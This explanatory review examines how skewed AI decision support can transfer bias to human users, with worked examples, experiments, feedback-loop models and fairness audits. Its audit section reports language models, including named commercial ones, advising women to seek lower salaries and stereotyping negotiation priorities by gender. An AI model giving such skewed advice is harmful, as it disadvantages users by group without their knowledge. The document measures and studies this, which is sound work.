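# Can biased AI advice make people more biased? Theory, experiments, workplace records and fairness audits

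## What it means for AI advice to make people more biased

A recruiter reads applications for accounting jobs and invites men and women to interview at the same rate. Then the employer buys a screening tool that scores every applicant, and the tool gives men higher scores than equally qualified women. The recruiter still makes each decision, but after some weeks of seeing the scores, the recruiter invites men at a higher rate than women.

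In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick candidates for interview. Without AI recommendations, or with even-handed ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The usual safeguard against a faulty hiring tool is a person who checks its output. The paper cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review.

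The recruiter's tool is an example of *decision support*, which is software that recommends, scores or ranks while a person makes the decision. The tool has a *skew* towards men. A skew is a systematic difference in an AI system's output between demographic groups that the relevant facts do not justify. (If the men were better accountants, higher scores for them would not be a skew.) The *baseline* is how biased people's judgements are before, or without, any AI advice. In this example, it is the recruiter's even record from before the tool arrived. The recruiter then drifted towards favouring men, which is *bias transfer*, a shift in people's judgements towards the skew of the AI system that advises them.

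### Four claims that need separate evidence

"Biased AI makes people biased" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to shift from one meaning to another. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) moves within a few lines from hiring experiments, in which participants mirrored a model's racial preferences, to a "vicious loop" in which skewed outputs shape decisions, decisions shape outcomes, and outcomes become training data for the next model. Each step is plausible, but the hiring experiments are evidence only for the first, from outputs to decisions.

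The weakest claim is that people follow skewed advice. Showing this requires comparing decisions made with and without the advice on similar cases, ideally with the advice assigned at random. A high rate of agreement between person and tool is not enough, because the person might have made the same decisions without the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge ruling on bail saw a computed recommendation in a randomly selected share of cases. The rulings matched the recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge saw it and about 70% of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points.

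A stronger claim is that advice causes *amplification*, which is bias transfer that leaves people more biased than their own baseline, in the same direction. To test this, researchers have to measure the baseline, either in the same people before any advice or in a comparable group that never gets advice. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) measured it in the same people for gender stereotypes in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because people change with practice. In the face-judging task in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a small initial bias had vanished by the later baseline rounds, before any advice appeared. Including a group that works unaided for the whole session guards against mistaking the effect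 of practice for the effect of advice.

Biased advice can influence people without amplifying their existing bias. If someone who favours men follows advice that favours women, the bias in the advice has transferred, but the person's original bias has shrunk. Wilson and colleagues' participants show bias transfer but not, strictly, amplification, because on average they had no bias to begin with. Many papers use "amplification" more loosely, and some use it to mean that a model exaggerates the patterns in its training data.

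A further claim is that the bias remains after the advice stops. The evidence for this is *carry-over*, which is bias transfer that appears in judgements people make without seeing advice on the case at hand. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had one group work with a faulty AI system and another work without it, then had both groups work unaided and compared their errors. Glickman and Sharot instead recorded each judgement just before showing the advice on that case, and the advice continued from case to case. Both designs can detect carry-over because participants have no advice on the case to copy. But only a test after the advice has ended can show that the bias outlasts it, and a test later in the same session provides little evidence about whether the bias lasts into the following month.

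The broadest claim is that society as a whole becomes more biased, and it does not follow from the others. Suppose half of all recruiters favour men by 10 percentage points and half favour women by 10, so that men and women do equally well across the market. Then every recruiter adopts the same tool, which favours men by 6 points, and follows it exactly. Each recruiter is now less biased, but women as a group are worse off. Individuals can also become more biased without society doing so, because if their tools favour different groups, many of the individual shifts may cancel out.

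To settle the matter, researchers would need years of decisions from whole populations, and from similar populations that had little contact with AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) says the outcome depends on conditions such as how few companies supply the models, how alike the models' outputs are, how many people take the advice and how closely they follow it. It calls the long-run consequences "genuinely unknown" and adds that a human baseline free of AI influence may no longer exist.

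### A worked example

In this invented example, a recruiter slightly favours men from the start. At each stage, 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, so any gap between the selection rates for men and women counts as bias.

| Stage | Men invited | Women invited | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter alone | 32% | 28% | 4 | 0.88 |
| Tool's recommendations | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.50 |
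| Recruiter with the tool | 36% | 24% | 12 | 0.67 |
| Recruiter after the tool has gone | 34% | 26% | 8 | 0.76 |

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here women's rate over men's. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) use such a ratio for recruiters at a Danish job portal and mention the American rule of thumb that values below 0.8 are unacceptable.

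The recruiter's baseline bias is 4 points. With the tool it rises to 12, so the bias transfer is 12 − 4 = 8 points. All 8 count as amplification because the recruiter already favoured men. After the tool is removed, the bias is 8 points, so the carry-over is 8 − 4 = 4 points, or half of the transfer.

The *propagation ratio* is the bias in people's advised judgements divided by the bias in the advice. Here it is 12 / 20 = 0.6. Allan and colleagues use this measure, which is useful for comparing studies with advice of different strength. However, it does not subtract the baseline, so a recruiter who ignored the tool completely would still score 4 / 20 = 0.2.

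The same feature makes *stereotype-reinforcing* advice (advice that fits a common belief about a group) look more persuasive than *stereotype-challenging* advice (advice that contradicts one). Suppose the recruiter averages their own judgement with the tool's, which gives the gap of (4 + 20) / 2 = 12 points above. If the tool instead favours women by 20 points, the average is (4 − 20) / 2 = −8, a gap of 8 points in favour of women and a ratio of 8 / 20 = 0.4. The recruiter gives the advice the same weight in both cases, yet the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Allan and colleagues found higher ratios for reinforcing advice, and this arithmetic may explain some of the difference.

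A study also needs many more decisions than one recruiter makes in a week. With 100 applicants of each sex, the standard error of the gap is about 6.5 points, so a baseline gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance, and even the 12-point gap with AI advice falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Why the baseline matters

Imagine a second recruiter who is much worse alone, inviting 38% of the men and 22% of the women. This recruiter gets a milder tool, which recommends 34% of the men and 26% of the women, and also splits the difference. The result is 36% and 24%, the same figures as for the first recruiter with the stronger tool. One recruiter's gap has grown from 4 points to 12 and the other's has fallen from 16 to 12. Nobody could tell the two apart from the advised decisions alone. Nor would inspecting the milder tool settle it: with an impact ratio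 of 0.76 it falls below the American rule of thumb, and still it made the decisions fairer. (The propagation ratio is 12 / 8 = 1.5, which looks alarming and isn't.)

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) reports an experiment supporting the idea that what counts as good advice depends on whether the person receiving it is biased. Participants estimated how well test-takers had done in mathematics, with the average score of similar people as an aid. Some saw an average that pooled men and women, and others saw a separate average for each sex. Those who saw the pooled average rated women below men, while those who saw separate averages did not. In the model behind the experiment, a pooled average carries no information about how men and women differ, so it doesn't correct a person's wrong beliefs about that difference. Removing gender from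 a tool is a natural way to make it fair, but here it left participants' bias uncorrected.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise notes that unbiased AI may reduce its user's bias. The final decision can also be more or less biased than both the person and the tool. Kaya and Bogers found that an AI tool alone produced less gender-fair candidate lists than recruiters searching by hand, but recruiters who saw the tool's list before doing their own search produced the fairest lists.

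### Two senses of "bias"

In the recruiting example, "bias" means unequal treatment of groups, but in much of the experimental work it means error that leans one way. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, call the first "inequality biases" and the second "error biases", and stress that a system can have one without the other. A tool that adds ten points to every applicant's score has an error bias but treats men and women alike. Unequal treatment is also not always unfair. Their example is a financial questionnaire that asks US citizens about their green card status, which would be better designed if it treated citizens and non-citizens differently.

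For their dot-estimation task, Glickman and Sharot define bias in the error sense as the average of (response − truth), keeping the sign, and inaccuracy as the average size of the error. If the truth is 50, guesses of 40 and 60 have an inaccuracy of 10 and a bias of zero, while guesses of 60 and 60 have an inaccuracy of 10 and a bias of 10. Neither measure involves groups of people, and neither does Vicente and Matute's task, in which participants sorted images of coloured cells. Experiments like these can show that people pick up a consistent bias from a machine. People may not pick up a bias against women or Black applicants in the same way, because they have beliefs and scruples about those groups that they do not have about coloured cells.

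The same result can also be biased in one sense but not in the other. In the mathematics experiment by Gillis and colleagues, women had done better than men. When participants with separate averages rated the sexes equally, the gap in treatment was gone, but the equal ratings were an error that still underrated women. The *Algorithmic Fairness* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related distinction between the complaint that someone was not treated as well as others and the complaint that someone was not treated as they should have been.

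Bias can also mean, as in signal detection theory, how readily a person says yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that recommendations made participants say yes more readily while their performance stayed the same, a change that a study of accuracy alone would miss. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026), a computer analysis of 6,520 articles, found no shared definition of bias. Some articles treat it as a statistical setting to adjust, others as a social harm.

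Bias in the error sense can only be measured against a right answer, and many of the most important decisions have no right answer or make it impossible to observe. There is no right answer, for example, about which character traits fit a stranger's face. In bail cases there is one, but once a judge demands cash bail, no one learns what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. Hiring has it too, since an employer never sees the work of the people it turned away. Experimenters often avoid the problem by making the candidates equal in advance. Wilson and colleagues had 40 people rate invented work histories and kept the four closest in quality for each job. Real applicants can't be made equal, so Kaya and Bogers compare selection rates among candidates who count as qualified, and the result depends on how "qualified"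 is defined.

The evidence comes from audits, experiments and the records of systems in use. Audits measure a system's skew with no user present. Experiments compare the judgements that members of the public and professionals make with and without advice. Records cover real decisions but seldom allow a clean comparison. The Danish recruiters, for example, chose when to consult the tool. Other studies test countermeasures, such as the warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

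## How bias could pass from a system to its user

The recruiter in the worked example gave equal weight to their own view and the tool's. Most people give advice less weight than that. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers compute the *weight of advice* as (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate), which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight was 37% when participants had no sign of the advice's quality, 32% when the signs were bad and 48% when they were good.

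### The weighted-advice model

The simplest theory of bias transfer turns this habit into a rule:

final judgement = w × own view + (1 − w) × AI's view

Here w is the weight on one's own view, so the weight of advice is 1 − w. The rule works for gaps between groups as well as for single estimates. If the recruiter's baseline gap is 4 points in favour of men, the tool's is 20, and the recruiter puts 30% of the weight on the tool, the advised gap is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 8.8 points. A recruiter who defers to the tool on a random 30% of applicants and decides the rest alone will also have a gap of 8.8 points on average, without consciously averaging anything.

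Under this rule, a user's final bias always falls between their initial bias and the system's, so a tool with a 20-point gap can't push a user's gap above 20 points. Biased advice reduces a user's bias if it is less biased than the user, as the milder tool did for the second recruiter.

This is easy to test by randomly assigning people to tools with different skews. The gap in their decisions should equal the gap in the advice multiplied by the weight they give it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, ran an experiment of this kind on pension choices, with no demographic groups involved. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios.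 Individual responses varied widely. Nineteen per cent of participants changed nothing, while most of those who revised their portfolios moved about halfway towards the recommendation. Adding a short rationale to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

The 30% weight in the example is only an illustration. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which the estimated weight on a personal AI's advice depended on the method: 55% when fitted across all forecasts, but 41% when calculated revision by revision. A weight of 55% would widen the recruiter's gap from 8.8 points to 12.8.

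A fixed weight is also a strong assumption, since sensible people would rely less on a tool when they have useful information it lacks. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people give the tool much the same weight either way. If so, a recruiter who can see that a woman's application is excellent will still mark her down when the tool gives her a low score.

### What changes the weight

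*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure one sees. According to *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Suppose a recruiter would give an applicant 80 unaided, the tool shows 60, and anything from 70 upwards seems reasonable. The recruiter works up from 60 and stops at 70. The result is the same as giving the tool's score 50% of the weight, but the recruiter may not particularly trust the tool. Anchoring therefore implies that a score will influence users more if they see it before the application than after, and that even a score they know to be arbitrary will have some effect.

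How much people defer to advice depends on what they believe about the adviser. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm instead of a person. This preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise, so it may not predict well how professionals respond to decision support. Lay people don't always show the preference either. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the fitted weight was 0.55 for both the human expert and the personal AI.

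People might defer to a machine because they think it is accurate, or because disagreeing with it feels out of line. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) argue for the second explanation. They propose that algorithms are seen as legitimate at work, which puts users under social pressure to conform, in addition to any confidence in the machine or wish to save effort. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. If people defer because they think the tool is accurate, showing them its mistakes should lower the weight they give it. If they are conforming, they should follow even recommendations they can see are wrong, and stop doing so once their employer makes clear that they may overrule the tool.

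Time pressure can increase both the weight people give to advice and their own bias. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that hurried people stop adjusting sooner from an anchor, such as the tool's advice, and cites evidence that time pressure strengthens implicit racial bias. Suppose a deadline raises the weight on the tool from 30% to 50% and the recruiter's own gap from 4 points to 6. With the skewed tool, the advised gap rises from 8.8 points to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 20 = 13. With a tool that treats men and women alike, it rises only from 2.8 to 3. An experiment that varies the deadline but uses only one kind of tool could therefore show either a large effect of time pressure or almost none.

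The evidence on time pressure doesn't fully match the theory. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted pathology, time pressure didn't make people follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the consequences worse when they did. AI assistance improved performance overall.

### Learning the pattern

So far the recruiter's own view has not changed, so removing the tool would immediately return the gap to 4 points. But a person who sees hundreds of scores may learn the pattern in them and start to believe that men are better at accounting. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, call learning a neglected advantage of taking advice. It is an advantage when the advice is sound, but learning from skewed advice would produce carry-over, meaning bias that remains after the tool is removed.

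Suppose the recruiter's own gap moves 10% of the way towards the tool's each week. After five weeks, it has risen from 4 points to 20 − 16 × 0.9⁵ = 10.6. The gap in decisions made with the tool's advice is then 0.7 × 10.6 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.4 points. If the tool is removed, the gap in the recruiter's decisions falls to 10.6 points, still above the original 4.

If users learn a bias from a system's advice, they should therefore still show it when they decide without the system. The bias should be stronger the more examples they have seen, and it should develop only if the system's errors consistently favour one group. Users would have no such pattern to learn from a tool whose mistakes are just as large but favour men and women equally often.

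People may not notice when a system's bias passes to them. Glickman and Sharot asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants reported more influence from an accurate algorithm than from a biased one, although the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy. Asking recruiters whether a tool has swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out.

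### Selective adherence

*Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a group. It can explain decisions that are more biased than both the person and the tool, which weighted averaging can't.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested the idea in 2023 in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, alongside other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from a machine or a person, so selective adherence isn't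 specific to AI. A third experiment, with civil servants, showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that a national scandal shortly before it, over a discriminatory algorithm for detecting benefits fraud, had made officials more alert to discrimination. The effect may also not be robust.

This example shows how much harm selective adherence could do even when the tool is even-handed. As before, 100 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and the recruiter alone would invite 32 men and 28 women. The tool recommends 30 of each. The recruiter defers to the tool in half the cases where it recommends a man or turns down a woman, but in only a tenth of the cases where it turns down a man or recommends a woman. In the remaining cases the recruiter decides as they would alone, and for simplicity those decisions are unrelated to the tool's.

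| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 30 | 30 |
| Recommended and invited | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| Not recommended but invited | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Total invited | 40.0 | 20.4 |

For the men, the 30 recommendations yield 30 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 19.8 invitations, and the 70 rejections yield 70 × 0.9 × 0.32 = 20.2. The gap between men and women is almost 20 points, though the recruiter's own gap was 4 points. The tool's gap was zero, so an audit of the tool alone would find nothing wrong. The recruiter defers to the tool in 30% of cases overall, and deferring at that rate for both sexes would have shrunk the recruiter's gap from 4 points to 2.8.

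Selective adherence is hard to tell apart from ordinary agreement without measuring what people would decide without advice. Suppose someone would invite 60% of men and 40% of women on their own, and defers to an even-handed tool on a random 30% of cases. When the tool recommends a man, this person agrees 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of the time. When it recommends a woman, they agree 58% of the time. This looks like selective adherence, but the person gives the advice the same weight for both sexes, and the tool has cut the gap in invitation rates from 20 points to 14.

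The same ambiguity affects a well-known policing study. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023) used a mock predictive policing system to test whether Dutch police officers defer to machines or look for confirmation of what they already think. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations didn't affect their trust. The paper notes that this reliance on intuition is reassuring when the AI is wrong but discouraging for anyone who hopes that fair AI will correct biased people. But officers who act on their intuition will appear to follow any advice that matches it, even if the advice has no influence on them.

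Measuring how far people move creates the opposite problem, because it can hide selective adherence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants judged the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI verdict and then revised their estimate. Those who began near certainty moved more when the AI contradicted them than when it agreed. This does not refute selective adherence, because someone who is already 95% sure can move only 5 points in one direction but 95 in the other. A fair test would compare how much of the available distance people cover. To support selective adherence, it would also have to find a difference by group, with advice against women influencing people more than equally surprising advice against men. Allan and colleagues' finding that advice influences people less when it challenges stereotypes fits this prediction, though the finding is subject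 to the arithmetic problem with the propagation ratio.

Selective adherence may also involve failing to notice bias. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people job applicants' scores from either a biased or an unbiased hiring algorithm and let them edit the scores. When asked, about 60% of those with the biased algorithm didn't report noticing the bias. People with more negative attitudes towards the disadvantaged group were more likely to miss it. Even so, participants on average made more changes to the biased scores than to the unbiased ones. Some apparently corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the overall pattern.

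### Cover or mirror

A biased recommendation could give people an excuse to act on a bias they already had, rather than give them a new one. A recruiter who would hesitate to reject a woman on a hunch might do it without a qualm if she could be rejected for scoring 58 out of 100. A tool might also make bias easier to see, because people can look at a machine's choices without feeling accused.

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) provides direct evidence for the second possibility. It found that people saw more bias in the decisions of algorithms trained on their own decisions than in the decisions themselves. Morewedge describes the nine experiments in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. Participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings using relevant details, such as star ratings, alongside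 an irrelevant cue to race, age, gender or attractiveness. They then saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on them, and judged how far the irrelevant cue had affected the ratings. The difference appeared even when the researchers had only relabelled the participants' own ratings as an algorithm's. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and they were more likely to do so when they believed an algorithm had produced them. The corrected ratings were less biased.

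Morewedge's explanation is that people judge their own fairness by their intentions, and they don't remember intending to discriminate. They can judge an algorithm or another person only by the results.

Bias was easier to detect in these conditions than it would be in a recruiter's work. The researchers told participants which bias to look for and showed them a summary of many ratings. A recruiter who sees one score at a time has no such summary and can't detect a 5-point skew from any single score. Participants were also reviewing past decisions, without a recommendation about what to do next. People who see bias in an algorithm could still use it to excuse their own, since Morewedge notes that people blame the algorithm even when it has learned from their choices.

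Both effects could be real, and experiments could test for each. If tools provide cover, people should follow a biased recommendation more often when they must justify the decision to someone else and can cite the tool. The increase should be largest among people who were already prejudiced. If tools act as mirrors, showing users the tool's selection rates for men and women should make them depart from its advice, and more often than showing them their own rates would.

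### When decisions become training data

The discussion so far has assumed that the system stays the same while its user changes. But many developers retrain their systems on what users did, which creates a feedback loop. This loop is the main subject of *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025).

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when such a loop stays stable. In one of their examples, a dataset contains photographs of female health workers, and 67% are labelled "nurse". Nobody can tell the doctors from the nurses by sight, so a model that always gives its best guess labels every new photograph "nurse". If these are added to the dataset and are as numerous as the old photographs, the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that labels a random two thirds of the new photographs "nurse" is right less often, but it keeps the share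 at 67%.

In the general model, each round adds m examples that people labelled by themselves and k that the current model labelled, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the largest amount by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. As long as δ doesn't grow as the data accumulate, the model's bias never strays from that of the original human data by more than

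(m + k) / m × δ

If δ is 2 points, the limit is 4 points when people supply half the new labels and 10 points when they supply a fifth. There is no limit when they supply none.

Taori and Hashimoto tested this by retraining image models over many rounds. In a dataset where half the pictures showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of the labels were model-made, and by 0.3 points when half were. Accuracy improved over the same rounds, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the increase. The bias in gender labels was much larger. For activities mostly associated with women, 70% of the people in the original data were female, but the first model already predicted 90%. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula gives no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the models predicted 97% female when most labels were model-made and 95%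 when half were, so the large error in the first model did more harm than the shortage of human labels. Predictions for activities associated with men drifted towards men in the same way.

Decision support complicates the analysis because the people who supply the labels have seen the tool's advice. The weighted-advice model can be extended to cover this. Suppose the recruiter's own gap stays at 4 points, the recruiter gives the tool 30% weight, and each retraining reproduces the advised decisions and adds 2 points. (Models do sometimes exaggerate what they learn, as when Glickman and Sharot's image classifier enlarged a 3-point human bias.) The tool's gap then settles at 4 + 2 / 0.7 = 6.9 points. The recruiter's weight on their own view corresponds to the human share of labels in Taori and Hashimoto's formula. If the tool begins with a gap of 20 points, the gap shrinks to 10.8 after one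 retraining and 8.0 after two, because recruiters give 70% weight to their own less biased views.

That only works while the users' own views stay the same. If recruiters fully absorb the advice, so that the gap in one round's advised decisions becomes the gap in their own views in the next, nothing brings the tool's bias back down. Once the tool is 2 points more biased than they are, both gaps grow by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points a round until the recruiters invite only men. Taori and Hashimoto's proof likewise assumes that the distribution of unaided human labels stays the same, which they list as a limitation. So the loop's stability also depends on whether bias carries over after the advice stops.

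The conditions in which people supply the data can also affect how biased an algorithm becomes. In an experiment summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, participants chose among films recommended by strangers whose names showed whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed, and an algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased against the other group.

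A feedback loop can also distort a system's predictions when every label is correct. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers go each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they discover feed the next prediction. Officers find more crime where there are more officers, so the system keeps sending them back, and its predictions drift away from the historical record. Giving less weight to crimes found by officers the system sent would counter the drift. Hiring tools could drift in a similar way because of the selective labels problem, in which employers see the job performance only of people they hire.

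An employer could test for such loops by withholding the tool's advice from a random share of applications, then training one version of the tool on those decisions and another on decisions made with the advice. If the loop is doing harm, the second version should drift further from the recruiters' original baseline. Ordinary records rarely allow this comparison because, as Pedreschi and colleagues observe, they typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and platforms don't reveal how often they retrain their systems.

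## Audits of AI systems: which skews users meet

Whether a skewed tool makes a given user more or less biased depends on the direction of the skew. Researchers test for that direction with a *matched-pair audit*. They send a system two queries that are identical except for a cue to someone's group, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated sex, and compare the answers. Qualifications and circumstances can't justify a consistent difference between the answers, because they are the same in both queries.

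Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models as recruiters, using a method from studies in which economists sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They gave each model a real job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a yes or no on a phone interview. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave the man and the woman the same answer in about 95% of 48,048 pairs. It accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827, so the gap is (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. If gender made no difference, a split this uneven would almost never arise by chance.

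Matched-pair tests can detect smaller skews than comparisons of selection rates among different applicants. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* describes researchers who developed a matched-pair test because they found impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

Auditors also need to know how much a model's answers vary when the query stays the same. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini recommend jobs for male and female versions of the same résumés. In a small check on eight résumés, the top-five lists for men and women had an average overlap of 0.53, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists from exactly the same prompt overlapped by about as much (0.52), so the differences between the men's and women's lists are not by themselves evidence of steering.

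### Advice about the user's own job

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 queries about negotiating a job offer. The first 6,000 were open-ended questions, modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The supposed user stated their gender, age (35 or 45) and one of three occupations. The models gave men higher salary targets than women in every combination of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average. Both sexes got much the same advice on standard items such as health benefits, but the advice differed on less standard ones. Of the mentions of childcare support, 80% were in advice to women, while 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

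For the other 80,000 queries, Born and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. They put 20,000 queries to each of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Every model recommended a higher target for men. The gap was smallest for Llama, at $1,594, and largest for Claude, at $15,915. It averaged $5,820 across the four models, but only about $2,450 without Claude. All four also gave men a wider negotiating range. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women.

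Each model also ranked 25 negotiable terms by importance. Born and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means the models gave the term more priority for women. The ratio was 2.32 for remote or hybrid work, 2.26 for parental leave and 1.61 for flexible hours, but only 0.61 for stock options and other equity, 0.63 for relocation assistance and 0.75 for salary increases. If a term appeared in the upper part of the list half the time for men, it would appear there about 70% of the time for women at a ratio of 2.32, and about 38% of the time at a ratio of 0.61. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

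To see whether the pattern followed stereotypes, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with caregivers or breadwinners. The more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (rank correlation 0.71, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.86).

One objection is that women may, on average, care more about flexible hours than men do, so the models may be predicting preferences rather than stereotyping. Born and colleagues answer that the supposed users had said nothing about their families or what they wanted. They argue that applying a group average to such a person is discrimination even if the average is accurate. The objection is also weaker for salary, since a lower target has no obvious appeal to anyone.

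This kind of advice could widen inequality by a different route from the recruiter's scoring tool. A recruiter's biased decision harms an applicant, but a woman who follows advice to aim lower on her own job offer bears the loss herself, and her beliefs about women need not change. The effect would appear only across many users, as a wider gap between what men and women ask for. A recruiter's scruples about discrimination might limit the effect of a skewed tool, but such scruples don't help here because the user isn't judging anyone else. She also has no easy way to detect the skew, since each recommendation is reasonable taken alone and she never sees what the model would have told a man.

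According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work*, Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages, though not all of these concern a negotiation. The Next Web (2025) reported an earlier audit in which five models' salary advice also favoured men, by amounts that varied between fields. Employers can ask for the same help, and then the advice does concern a third party. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) tested advice to both employees and employers, with 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT.

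### Models that favour women in hiring

Despite these results, recent language models mostly don't favour men when asked whom to hire. Of the 13 models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias, only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured men. Ten of the twelve later models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no gap. Similarly for race, GPT-3.5 favoured applicants with White-sounding names, while later models favoured those with Black-sounding names or neither group.

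The gender gap was small in every model except Claude 3 Haiku, with impact ratios above 0.95. Claude 3 Haiku accepted roughly 22% of the men and 28% of the women. Its impact ratio for men was about 0.79, just below the American rule of thumb.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found a skew towards women in a Japanese setting too. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and had five models score each one under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard name and gender only reduced the gap to 0.14 points. Removing the names eliminated it, necessarily, because the male and female prompts were then identical.

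All four models in the negotiation audit also appear in at least one of these hiring audits. The table shows whom each model favoured.

| Model | Salary target for the user (Born and colleagues) | Phone interview, yes or no (Gao and colleagues) | Score for a Japanese résumé (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Men, by $15,915 | Not tested | Women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Men | No significant gap | Women |
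| GPT-5.4-mini | Men | No significant gap | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Men, by $1,594 | Women, by 0.53 points | No significant gap |

The choice of model can't fully explain the different results, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored women higher than men as applicants but recommended that they ask for far less money. The three audits also differ in language, occupation and prompt, so the table alone can't show that the task is responsible.

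In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave each model the same résumés and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to get the job, and they generally got higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay, though the overall gap was under 3 cents on the dollar. The experiments date from a 2024 thesis and used models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but they show that changing only the question can reverse the skew.

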